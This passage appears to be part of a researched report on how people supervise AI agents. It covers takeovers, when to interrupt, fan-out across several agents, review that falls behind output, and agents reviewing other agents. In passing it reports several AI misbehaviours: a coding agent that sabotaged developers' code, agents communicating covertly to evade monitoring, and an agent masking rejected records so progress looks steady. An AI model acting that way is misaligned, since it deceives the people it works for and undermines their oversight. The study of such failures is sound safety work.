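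The graph works because it shows a relationship that must hold if the analysis is sound and that many errors would break. The manager could use the same idea, and she would learn more from looking at either of two figures for five seconds than from reading log messages for an hour. The first is the number of customers by year of last order, which should be the same in both systems once she allows for merged and omitted records. The second is the share of phone numbers containing letters, which should be close to zero.

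The fly graph can also fail to reveal an error in frame numbering. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the neighbouring video frame. The graph still looks fine because the legs still alternate. A cue can reveal only the errors that change it, and somebody has to choose the cues beforehand.

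The studies of failed runs also suggest displaying the agent's main assumptions beside the evidence for each, and marking those it hasn't checked, since false beliefs cause so many failures. In the website example, the display would have shown "I am in the right folder" with no evidence beside it. Requirements should appear next to the actions that affect them, because even a language model caught more failures when it was given the requirements. For finished work, Dissanayake and colleagues propose that the software show what a passed check establishes and which requirements nobody has tested.

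These proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence that they help people find errors. Passi and Singh base theirs on fieldwork, and Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test theirs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) comes closer to providing such evidence with AgentMonBench, a benchmark for programs that search a long run for important choices the agent never brought to the user's attention and point to the evidence for them. It measures whether the program finds these choices, not whether a busy person would then judge them correctly. The Python experiment, in which some people misread their own test results, gives reason to doubt that they would.

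Research on agents that operate websites and other software doesn't settle how closely people should watch them either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, including Cocoa, as evidence that agents do better with a person involved than alone. That comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from watching the agent rather than from planning with it or supplying knowledge it lacks. To isolate the effect of watching, researchers would have to plant the same errors in every participant's runs and assign some people to watch throughout, some to check at intervals, and some to review only at the end.

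Of the displays in these studies, an ordinary alarm came closest to succeeding. When the automatic checks failed and a comment explained why, participants in the Python experiment readily recognized that the code was faulty. The alarm may also have made them more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had set off an alarm, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one trouble-free task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference may not replicate. If it does, a single trouble-free task is enough to remove most of the benefit.

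## Stepping in when something goes wrong

An alarm can alert the office manager to a mistake, but she still has to work out what the agent has done, decide whether to interrupt it, and act in a way that helps. Human-factors researchers have mostly studied the hardest case, in which the automation fails and the person monitoring it must take over the work.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been watching automation take over more slowly, and less well, than people who have been doing the work all along. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, use the term broadly. In their view, an operator is out of the loop even if her job is to accept or reject a computer's actions, because she no longer controls the process directly. Someone who answers every permission prompt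 can therefore have the problem too. The run can't continue without her, but she is judging the agent's choices instead of making her own. (Writers on automated driving have used the term so freely that Merat and colleagues (2019) set out to define it precisely.)

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, attribute the out-of-the-loop problem to a possible loss of manual skill and of situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A person watching an automated system may lose it because she has become complacent or less vigilant, because she follows decisions passively instead of making them, or because the automation changes the feedback she gets.

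Kaber and Endsley give an example of changed feedback from a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. An engine gradually failed, but the autopilot compensated, so the pilot was unaware of the failure. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the plane fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. An agent can hide a problem in a similar way. If the new system keeps rejecting records and the agent keeps reformatting them until the system accepts them, the manager sees only steady progress.

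In the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, until the system failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause of this loss. If they are right, letting the manager make some of the decisions may help more than telling her to watch more closely, because even attentive watching is passive.

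Keeping some of the decisions may not be enough, though. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes moving toward the centre of a screen, with the work divided between student and computer in ten different ways. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer handed full control back three times, for a minute each time. During normal operation, the students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer only helped to carry it out. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), apparently a fuller report of the same experiment, found that taking people out of the execution made them recover less well when the automation failed. People who use AI agents mostly leave the execution to them.

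### More automation, harder takeovers

Single experiments on this subject disagreed, so Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The stages of a task are, in order, gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher if the machine does more of the work at a given stage or takes on later stages. The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 that it always fell.

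While the automation worked, people with more of it usually performed better, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and they had to do the task by hand, people who had used more automation tended to do worse (−0.34 across 9 experiments). Their situation awareness also tended to be lower (−0.29 across 11). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 2025).

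Onnasch and colleagues found no medium degree of automation that brought most of the benefit without the difficult takeovers. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains that researchers had hoped for one. Onnasch and colleagues did find a stronger effect in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a correlation of −0.90 for takeover performance. But only two of the six had measured takeovers, and the same three researchers ran both, so the figure deserves little weight.

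Most of the 18 experiments used students, and the results may not hold in real workplaces. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind.

With that caution, the classical findings suggest that people who use agents will find it hard to take over when something goes wrong. An agent gathers information, analyses it, chooses actions and carries them out, which is about as high a degree of automation as the experiments covered. Its user can therefore expect good results in routine work, but will probably be least prepared to step in when the agent fails.

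### The agent can wait, unlike a car

Takeovers are especially dangerous in a car because there is so little time. Schwarz cites findings that drivers taking over from a highly automated system may need about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilize the car fully. Yet researchers have tested warnings that came only five or seven seconds before an obstacle. These figures suggest that the time available matters a great deal, but they don't measure how strongly it predicts the quality of a takeover.

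The office manager can usually pause the agent, and the customer records will stay as they are while she reads, whereas a car or plane keeps moving. Pausing removes much of the harm of taking over slowly, but not the harm of taking over without understanding what happened. She may have to reconstruct hundreds of the agent's actions to find where it went wrong. Asking the agent to explain may save her an hour, but if it has been acting on a false belief, its explanation will probably repeat it.

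The manager may also know less than the classical operator did. A pilot learned to fly before supervising an autopilot, but the manager may never have moved a database herself. The term "out of the loop" may therefore not fit her, because it suggests that she used to do the task.

We still mostly have to infer whether people who use agents take over as badly as these findings suggest. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that agents weaken the operator's understanding of the system and shorten the time in which she can intervene. They don't test this, and they leave it as a priority for research, partly because it would take studies with human participants. Researchers have begun to study how an agent's autonomy affects the way people intervene, as in *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task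 Performance*. But nobody seems to have tested whether people handle the same failure worse when they have left the first half of a job to an agent than when they have done it themselves. Until someone does, we can reasonably expect the out-of-the-loop problem to occur with agents, but we shouldn't treat it as established.

### When the agent corrects itself

The expert system in the 1995 experiment failed, and people had to manage without it. An agent that makes a mistake is still running, and it may correct the mistake before anyone else could. Correcting a mistake without outside help is called self-recovery.

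In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how agents recover from their own errors, using 1,259 runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents and spreadsheets, or worked across several applications. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every mark. The agents had corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors in the final set, or 52%. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed at the next step and returned to the airline's site three steps later.

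Agents usually corrected errors quickly, with a median of two steps from error to recovery in the desktop tasks and three in the web tasks, though the slowest correction took 78. Agents that visibly recognized an error usually did so after about one step, but the repair sometimes took much longer. In 172 cases, the agent resolved the error without any clear sign of having noticed it.

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Share corrected | Uncorrected errors per run |
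|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 61% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 33% | 0.49 |

The last column matters more to a supervisor than the share corrected. Kimi K2.5 corrected a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors, so it left slightly fewer for someone else to deal with. GPT-5's low share isn't comparable with the others because GPT-5 did different tasks with different software. Both Claude models and GPT-5 date from 2025, and the leading models of autumn 2026 are more capable than any of the four. These newer models may correct more of their errors, or the errors they leave may be harder to notice.

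After correcting one error, an agent corrected a second of the same type in 76% of cases, compared with 48% when the second was of a different type. Duan and colleagues think the agent may reuse what it learned the first time. But part of the difference could arise without learning, because an agent that has just recovered from a misplaced click has shown that it can recover from misplaced clicks.

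Agents usually failed the task unless they corrected every marked error. They completed it in 60% of the runs where they corrected all of the errors, 18% where they corrected only some, and 21% where they corrected none. So if the manager sees the agent fix two mistakes, she shouldn't conclude that it can handle the third.

People still often intervene in long runs. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks by OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention. The figure covers only successful tasks, and some interventions may have been a single sentence. That share is far higher than the share of turns that people interrupt in Claude Code, though most of those turns end within a minute.

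### Whether to interrupt

If about half of the errors disappear by themselves, the manager shouldn't interrupt for every one she sees. Let *p* be the chance that the agent corrects the error, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *C* the cost of interrupting. Waiting costs her (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so she should intervene if

(1 − *p*)*L* > *C*

Suppose *p* is 0.52, the overall share in the study, and interrupting takes five minutes of her time. If an error would take 30 minutes to repair, her expected loss from waiting is 14.4 minutes, so she should intervene. The expected loss falls to 3.8 minutes for an eight-minute repair, so in that case she should wait. The two choices are equally good when the repair would take about 10.4 minutes.

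However, she shouldn't use 0.52 for every error. In the web tasks, agents corrected only 33% of their errors. At that rate, waiting on the eight-minute error would lose 5.4 minutes on average, so she should intervene. The chance that an agent will correct an error also falls the longer the error persists. In the desktop tasks, agents corrected 55% of their errors, and at least half of those corrections came within two steps. An error that remains after two steps therefore has at most about a 38% chance of being corrected by the agent. Many of the errors that agents correct themselves will be gone before a busy person has noticed and understood them.

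Duan and colleagues built a program that estimates whether an agent will correct a particular error. It uses the goal and up to five steps of the run, ending with the error. In tests on the three desktop models, it was right 74% to 77% of the time and identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent never corrected. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking a language model worked almost as well. The program was also told at which step the error occurred, which the manager wouldn't know. Nobody intervened in any of these runs, so the study can't show that following the predictions would have led to more completed tasks.

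The rule takes for granted that intervention works. Let *q* be the chance that the manager fixes the error, and suppose that by interrupting she gives up the agent's own chance of doing so. Intervening then costs *C* + (1 − *q*)*L*, and she should do it only if

(*q* − *p*)*L* > *C*

For the 30-minute error, she should intervene if *q* is 0.9, because the left side is 11.4 minutes. If *q* is 0.6, the left side is only 2.4 minutes, and she should leave the agent alone. A person who has lost track of the work (the out-of-the-loop problem) has a lower *q*. She also has a higher *C*, since she has to catch up before she can help. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, four people understood the evidence of a fault but failed to repair it.

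Even the longer rule leaves out a lot. The manager can apply it only to errors she knows about, and many surface late. It counts any correction as a success, but an agent might get past an obstacle in a way she would reject, such as dropping customer notes that the new system doesn't accept. It also undervalues interruptions that prevent repeated errors. Explaining once that relatives at the same address are different customers may prevent dozens of bad merges.

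Managers also shouldn't rely on averages when a loss would be permanent. If the agent is about to write to every customer, the manager should stop it even if it would probably change course, because a needless interruption takes only five minutes of her time and the letters can't be recalled once they are sent.

### Redirecting, taking over and undoing

After interrupting the agent, the manager can give it a new instruction, do part of the work herself, or reverse what it has done. Pilots and plant operators can do the equivalent of the first two, but they have much less ability to undo actions.

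| Intervention | Office manager | Pilot or plant operator |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Adds a rule about merging and lets the agent continue | Gives the autopilot a new heading, or changes a set point |
| Take over | Merges the doubtful pairs herself | Flies the plane or operates the plant by hand |
| Undo | Restores the new system from a copy made before the run | Can often return to an earlier altitude or temperature, but can't take back a collision or a leak |

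Redirecting usually takes the least work. But a pilot who enters a new heading knows fairly precisely how the autopilot will respond, while a manager who rewords an instruction has to wait and see how the agent interprets it. The agent also reads her correction alongside all the earlier text it is working from, including any false conclusions it has reached. If the agent has misunderstood what a field in the old database means, she may do better to start a new run with a better instruction than to keep correcting the old one.

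Unlike a pilot, who can take over flying the whole plane, the manager can't move 2,900 records by hand before the end of the day, so for her, taking over means doing a small piece of the job. Park and colleagues call this a manual fix. It requires much less situation awareness than landing a plane, provided the fault is confined to that piece.

The manager's great advantage is that she can sometimes undo a bad run without understanding exactly what went wrong. This works only if she has a record of how things were before the run and nothing else has come to depend on the agent's changes. Programmers usually have such a record in version control, and the manager has one if she copied the new system beforehand.

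Restoring a copy becomes less attractive as time passes. If the manager's colleagues have entered a dozen orders in the new system since the run began, restoring the copy will erase those too. She could reverse only the agent's changes, but she would need a log of what each field contained before. Merges are particularly hard to reverse. When the agent combines a mother's record with her daughter's and keeps one address, the merged record lacks the information needed to separate them. The manager can still find that information in the old database, which is another reason to forbid the agent to change anything there.

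None of this works on other people's systems. Her copy of the database can't undo a letter in a customer's inbox, and the most she can do is send another letter apologizing for the first. A refund returns the money from a mistaken charge, but the charge may already have caused the customer to miss a rent payment. The apology and the refund are new actions to make up for the old ones, and they can go wrong too.

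It is also easy to misjudge which actions reach the outside world. Suppose the new system sends a welcome message whenever it receives a new customer record. The agent can obey an instruction to contact nobody and still trigger 2,900 messages by importing the records. If a mailing service copies the customer list every hour, restoring the database won't correct the wrong names the service has already copied.

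The manager can avoid most of this by switching off outgoing mail and disconnecting the mailing service until she has reviewed the result. If a merge goes wrong, she will then lose little more than the time needed to restore the copy and rerun the job. If that takes eight minutes, she can wait to see whether the agent corrects the merge itself.

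## Supervising several agents at once

An office manager who can leave an agent alone for twenty minutes has time to start another one. While the first agent moves the customer records, a second could move the invoices and a third could tidy the product list. They are easy to start, but they will all bring her questions and finished work, and she can deal with only one at a time.

Robotics researchers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to run several robots. They used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise at once.

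### Neglect time and interaction time

Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, derived fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a supervisor can leave a robot or agent alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor must then spend on it before she can leave it alone again.

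Suppose each of the manager's agents can work for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of her time. Each agent goes through a cycle of 24 minutes and occupies her for 4 of them, so six agents fill the cycle exactly. In general, she can supervise (NT + IT)/IT agents, which is the same as

FO = NT/IT + 1

The extra one is the agent she is dealing with while the others work.

This assumes that the agents need her in turn, like patients with well-spaced appointments. In practice, two will sometimes need her together and one will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula for unmanned aircraft:

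FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

An aircraft might wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs her attention. If each of the manager's agents waits 4 minutes, her fan-out drops from 6 agents to 3.5.

However, the formula counts waiting as if it used up her time. That makes more sense for an aircraft, which burns fuel while it waits, than for an agent that has stopped to ask a question. The manager could run more than 3.5 agents if she doesn't mind the delay. But if her colleagues keep entering orders in the old database while an agent waits, the copy in the new system will be out of date by the time she answers.

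Neglect time is harder to apply to agents. A robot that has drifted off course is visibly in the wrong place, but many of the failed coding runs described earlier looked normal long after the decisive error. An agent's work may become unacceptable well before the agent stops, so the time until it stops is not its neglect time.

Records of run length have the same weakness. Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly longer, with no jump when a better model was released, and Anthropic suggests that experienced users' growing trust was one of the causes. The figures measure how long people left the agent alone, which may be longer or shorter than they safely could have.

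### Why review may set the limit

An operator who sends a robot to a doorway can check within seconds whether it got there. An agent's result often takes much longer to check. If the manager spends 12 minutes reviewing each run, her interaction time rises from 4 to 16 minutes. Even with no waiting, her fan-out is then 20/16 + 1, or 2.25.

She could start six agents anyway. Queueing theory has a standard model for one mechanic who looks after several machines, and it shows what would happen if the working and interaction times varied randomly around these averages. (The model uses exponential distributions, under which short times are common and very long ones are rare.)

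| Agents | Average wait without review | Runs per hour without review | Average wait with review | Runs per hour with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 min | 4.9 | 7 min | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 min | 7.1 | 17 min | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.6 min | 9.0 | 30 min | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 min | 10.7 | 45 min | 3.7 |
| 6 | 5.7 min | 12.1 | 60 min | 3.7 |

Each extra agent adds noticeably to the work done if the supervisor doesn't review it. When she does, she can finish at most 3.75 runs an hour, however many agents she starts, because each run takes 16 minutes of her time. Going from two agents to six adds less than one run an hour, and each agent then waits an hour on average for her attention. Faster agents wouldn't help much either, since they would only join the queue sooner.

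Agents that can work alone for longer won't necessarily raise the limit. Suppose every minute of an agent's work needs *r* minutes of review, and each run also needs *i* minutes for instructions and questions. Then

FO = NT/(*i* + *r* × NT) + 1

As neglect time grows, this approaches 1/*r* + 1. In the example, *r* is 12/20, or 0.6, so her fan-out could never exceed about 2.7, even if each agent worked alone all week. To supervise ten agents, she would have to review an hour of an agent's work in under seven minutes.

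That is possible for some work. Comparing the number of customers by year of last order takes about as long for 40,000 records as for 400, so *r* shrinks as the job grows. Reading merged pairs one by one takes longer when there are more of them, so *r* does not shrink in the same way. How many agents she can supervise therefore depends heavily on whether she can check the results quickly and reliably.

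### What operators managed with missiles and aircraft

In the best-known classical experiment on the limit, reported in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and operators redirected them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness fell too. Cummings and Guerlain noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

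Those numbers don't transfer to agents, because a missile that needs an occasional new target takes little of the operator's time. Performance also dropped once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time, and that finding transfers better. In the queueing example, the manager is busy 72% of the time with five agents if she doesn't review their work, and 74% with only two if she does. By this standard, her practical limit is below her fan-out, since the basic formula assumes she is busy every minute.

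Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared ways of supervising one, two or four simulated aircraft in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Their 12 participants generally performed better under management by consent, where the automation waits for approval, than under manual control or management by exception, where it acts unless the operator objects. This counts against the idea that someone supervising many machines should manage them by exception. But four aircraft produce far fewer requests than four coding agents would if each asked before every command, so the result is a poor guide to how well permission prompts would work with that many requests.

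### What developers manage with agents

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents. The participants estimated that they used several sessions at once for 45% of their coding and a single session for 49%. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions at once. For most participants, the maximum they had run at once on their own machine was between three and eight, though one described handing small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

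Three is close to the fan-outs calculated above, but those calculations used invented inputs, so the match may be a coincidence. The participants were also describing what they usually did, and nobody measured whether their work got worse with four agents. They typically started a second agent because they were tired of waiting for the first, so the usual number may depend as much on how long agents take as on how many a person can follow.

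The interviews support including waiting time. Participants most often missed when an agent had asked for clarification or hit an error, and would return to find the session stuck. They also ran into a problem that the fan-out formula leaves out because it treats agents as independent. Two agents may change the same file, and one participant found that reconciling such changes took longer than doing the jobs one after the other. The manager would have this problem if one agent merged two customer records while another was attaching invoices to the one that disappeared. Using the second agent could then leave her worse off than having only one.

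Long and colleagues then built a tool that identifies which tasks conflict, proposes an order for them, and shows on one screen which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers from the same company, most of them fairly new to running several agents. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six comparable tasks without it.

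| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (self-rating out of 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (self-rating out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (self-rating out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

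The last two differences weren't statistically significant. The developers got more done and felt much better informed, but they felt no more able to correct an agent that was going wrong. One said the tool gave them "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of asking follow-up questions.

The experiment is good evidence that better coordination can raise output from several agents. It provides little evidence about the limit that review imposes, because Long and colleagues didn't require anyone to review or merge the code. They checked the implementation only lightly, to confirm that completed tasks corresponded to real changes. The gain of roughly one agent might shrink if each developer had to vouch for the result. Developers also watched a short video about supervising parallel agents before they used the tool, so some of the improvement may have come from the video's advice. Six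 of the eight who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it.

Claims about much larger numbers of agents mostly come from people describing their own work. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, chief executive Julien Danjou describes using five to twenty agents at once for marketing, sales, personnel policy and other jobs. On a good day he keeps to about six. With fifteen, he loses track of what they are doing and approves sales emails he hasn't really read.

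Danjou's account is a single anecdote, but it usefully distinguishes between kinds of work. He can leave an agent for hours on a large mechanical job, whereas design work needs a decision from him every couple of minutes. One person's fan-out may therefore vary between twenty and two on the same day, depending on the work. He recommends letting several agents finish and reviewing their work together, to avoid repeatedly switching between jobs. He also wants summaries that he can judge in ten seconds. These would cut interaction time, but ten seconds is too short to discover that a summary is wrong.

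### Which question to answer first

The manager could also supervise more agents if they asked her fewer questions. Some answers are already in the firm's emails or records, so an agent can look there before interrupting her. But a long search wastes time if the agent still has to ask her afterward.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse this choice mathematically. In their model, each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search for the information, ask a person whom all the agents share, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is in the records, and *a* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

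*pa*(1 − *a*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *a*)^*k*)

If *p* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.8, the first search has a 24% chance of success. If it fails, the answer probably isn't there, and a second search has only about a 6% chance of success. An agent should therefore usually give up quickly.

An agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person may answer while it works. The records agent could ask about the two sisters who share a house, then copy the customers whose records don't raise that question. If it finds the answer in an old email first, it can withdraw the question. For this reason, Wang, Liu and Wang warn against judging agents by how often they ask. An agent that asks early and keeps working may use the manager's time better than one that rarely asks but sits idle while it waits for an answer.

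They also prove that no method that scores each agent separately can always pick the best question to answer next. Answering one agent delays the others, so the best choice depends on all the waiting questions. Robotics researchers had already modelled how to share an operator among several robots. The new element is that an agent can search for what it needs instead of asking, which leaves the person free to help the other agents.

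Wang, Liu and Wang designed a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible. It cut costs by 18% compared with agents that always asked, and by 29% compared with agents that searched once and then asked. Most of that gain came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking. Taking the other agents into account cut costs by only 1.1% on average, but by 12% with 48 tasks.

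Language-model agents then carried out purchasing tasks in groups of four. When searching was expensive, accounting for the other agents saved 11% if the person was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if the person was always available. The 11% figure is very uncertain because the result varied so much between the ten trials.

A script stood in for the manager and always answered correctly, whereas a real manager with eight questions waiting may answer the last few carelessly. In the model, agents also always detect when they need an answer and wait for it, but the developers in earlier sections often found that their agents had guessed. Better scheduling can't prevent these guesses, because the agents never ask a question.

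### When output outgrows review

The best long-term evidence on review comes from a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and output per engineer had roughly doubled.

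The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number per reviewer doubled. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that the amount of code per reviewer more than doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
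| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if people had a fixed amount of attention for careful review and simply approved the rest. But reviewers may have read the code they approved silently, since some changes need no comment and AI tools may already have pointed out the obvious faults.

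The decline also affected code not written by AI. When He, Agarwal and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those attributed to AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The volume of work seems to have reduced scrutiny of all pull requests.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden rise in serious faults. But a security hole or badly organized code may cause no trouble for a year, and He, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would miss such problems. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may gain less output and have less need to change how they review code.

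*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a related pattern in open-source projects for AI research and development. Humans continued to review roughly 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout. These contributors already got far less review than others before agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole gap.

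*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail. Judging by the software company's records, saturation can occur without looking like a breakdown. Work continued, review stopped without anyone having to announce it, and the measure of success kept rising.

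### Agents that check other agents

The software company responded by delegating much of the reviewing. Some other systems delegate monitoring to a program that watches several agents and alerts the person when one seems stuck. Others delegate approval, as Claude Code does with its classifier. In each case, the supervisor delegates part of the supervision as well as the work being supervised.

Using an agent to review runs can raise fan-out considerably. If the manager has a reviewing agent check every run and fully reviews only one in four herself, her average review time falls from 12 minutes to 3. Her interaction time then falls to 7 minutes, and her fan-out rises from 2.25 to about 3.9. Whether this helps her depends on what the reviewing agent misses.

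A second reviewer is most valuable if it notices what the first one overlooks. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 20% of serious faults. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 4%. If they always missed the same faults, both would miss 20%, and the second would be useless. In general, if *m* is the share each misses and *c* is the correlation between their misses, both will miss

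*m*² + *cm*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviews' misses, 12% of faults would get past both, three times as many as the manager would expect if the reviews were independent.

Agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If the model has learned something false about how a database stores dates, the reviewing agent will probably accept code that relies on it. Using different models may not solve this, because companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't show how often a reviewing agent would miss another agent's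 faults, since the models were answering test questions and not reviewing code, but it is a reason not to assume that agents' errors are independent.

Reviewers can miss the same problems even if they weren't trained the same way. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the testers stopped only 6 of the commands that the classifier missed. At their overall rate they would have stopped about 16, so people and the classifier tended to overlook the same commands, perhaps because some commands look harmless to everyone.

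The reviewing agent may also repeat a mistake in its instructions. If the manager has told both agents that customers with the same surname and address are duplicates, the first will merge the two sisters' records and the second will confirm that the first followed the rule. She would do better to give the reviewing agent different evidence, such as the sisters' separate orders in the old database, and withhold the first agent's report. An ordinary program that compares totals can't judge whether a merge makes sense, but it may be even more useful because a plausible explanation can't change its result.

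The agents might also cooperate against the person, though this danger is more remote. Reid and colleagues list hidden communication that evades monitoring among the concerns about systems with many agents. Even without cooperating, two agents can undermine a review by making the same mistake.

The manager still has to decide what the reviewing agent should look for, settle the cases it flags, and find out how good it is. She can check a sample of the runs it has passed, but rare misses will take a long time to show up. If the agent wrongly passes 2% of runs, and she reviews a quarter of those it passes and notices half the faults in them, she will find about one miss per 400 runs on average. She can learn faster by planting faults in a test copy, for instance by merging two unrelated customers, and seeing whether the agent reports them, though this tests only the kinds of fault she thought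 to plant.

The supervisor also has to act on the monitoring program's warnings. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with a coding agent that sabotaged their code. Without a warning, 94% failed to detect the sabotage. When a monitoring program explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

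## What supervisors learn and which skills they lose

A warning helps a supervisor only if she knows enough about the work to judge the warning. She gains some of that knowledge through Sheridan's learn function, in which she uses what she learned from each run to plan the next.

The office manager discovered from her first run that her colleagues had been typing delivery instructions into the field for a second phone number. If she learns from this in Sheridan's sense, she will suspect that any field may contain something other than what its label says. Before an agent moves the invoices, she will open a few dozen to check what people have put in each field, even though invoices have no phone numbers.

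She could also add the lesson to the file that the agent reads before each run: "The second phone field may contain delivery instructions. Put any text in the notes." Or she could add an automatic check that rejects phone numbers containing letters. The agent will probably do better next time, whether or not she remembers the lesson.

### Where the lesson goes

Some of the developers whom Park and colleagues studied record lessons this way, in the optional "update assets" stage. One said that learning happens partly "at the system level", because the company's files accumulate and feed into later plans. Unlike a manager's memory, a written rule reaches the agent, works for her colleagues too, and remains after she leaves. An automatic check is even stronger, because it works even if the agent ignores the rule.

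But the rule covers fewer cases than the lesson did. It won't help if someone has been recording birthdays in the fax field, though a manager who remembers the first surprise might check there. She may also not notice when the rule becomes outdated, for instance if the firm takes on business customers whose numbers end in "ext. 12" and the agent moves the extensions to the notes. If the agent drafts the rule and she accepts it without much thought, the rule will improve the next run without improving her understanding.

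Some knowledge never reaches the file because the person has never put it into words. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarizes a study that observed 19 developers using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The main barrier to using the agent well was its lack of this tacit knowledge.

Supervisors can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. The same paper describes an experiment in which developers believed that Cursor had cut their task time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. That agent had limited abilities, so the slowdown may well be out of date. The misjudgement is more worrying, because a supervisor who is wrong about how the last run went will plan the next one badly.

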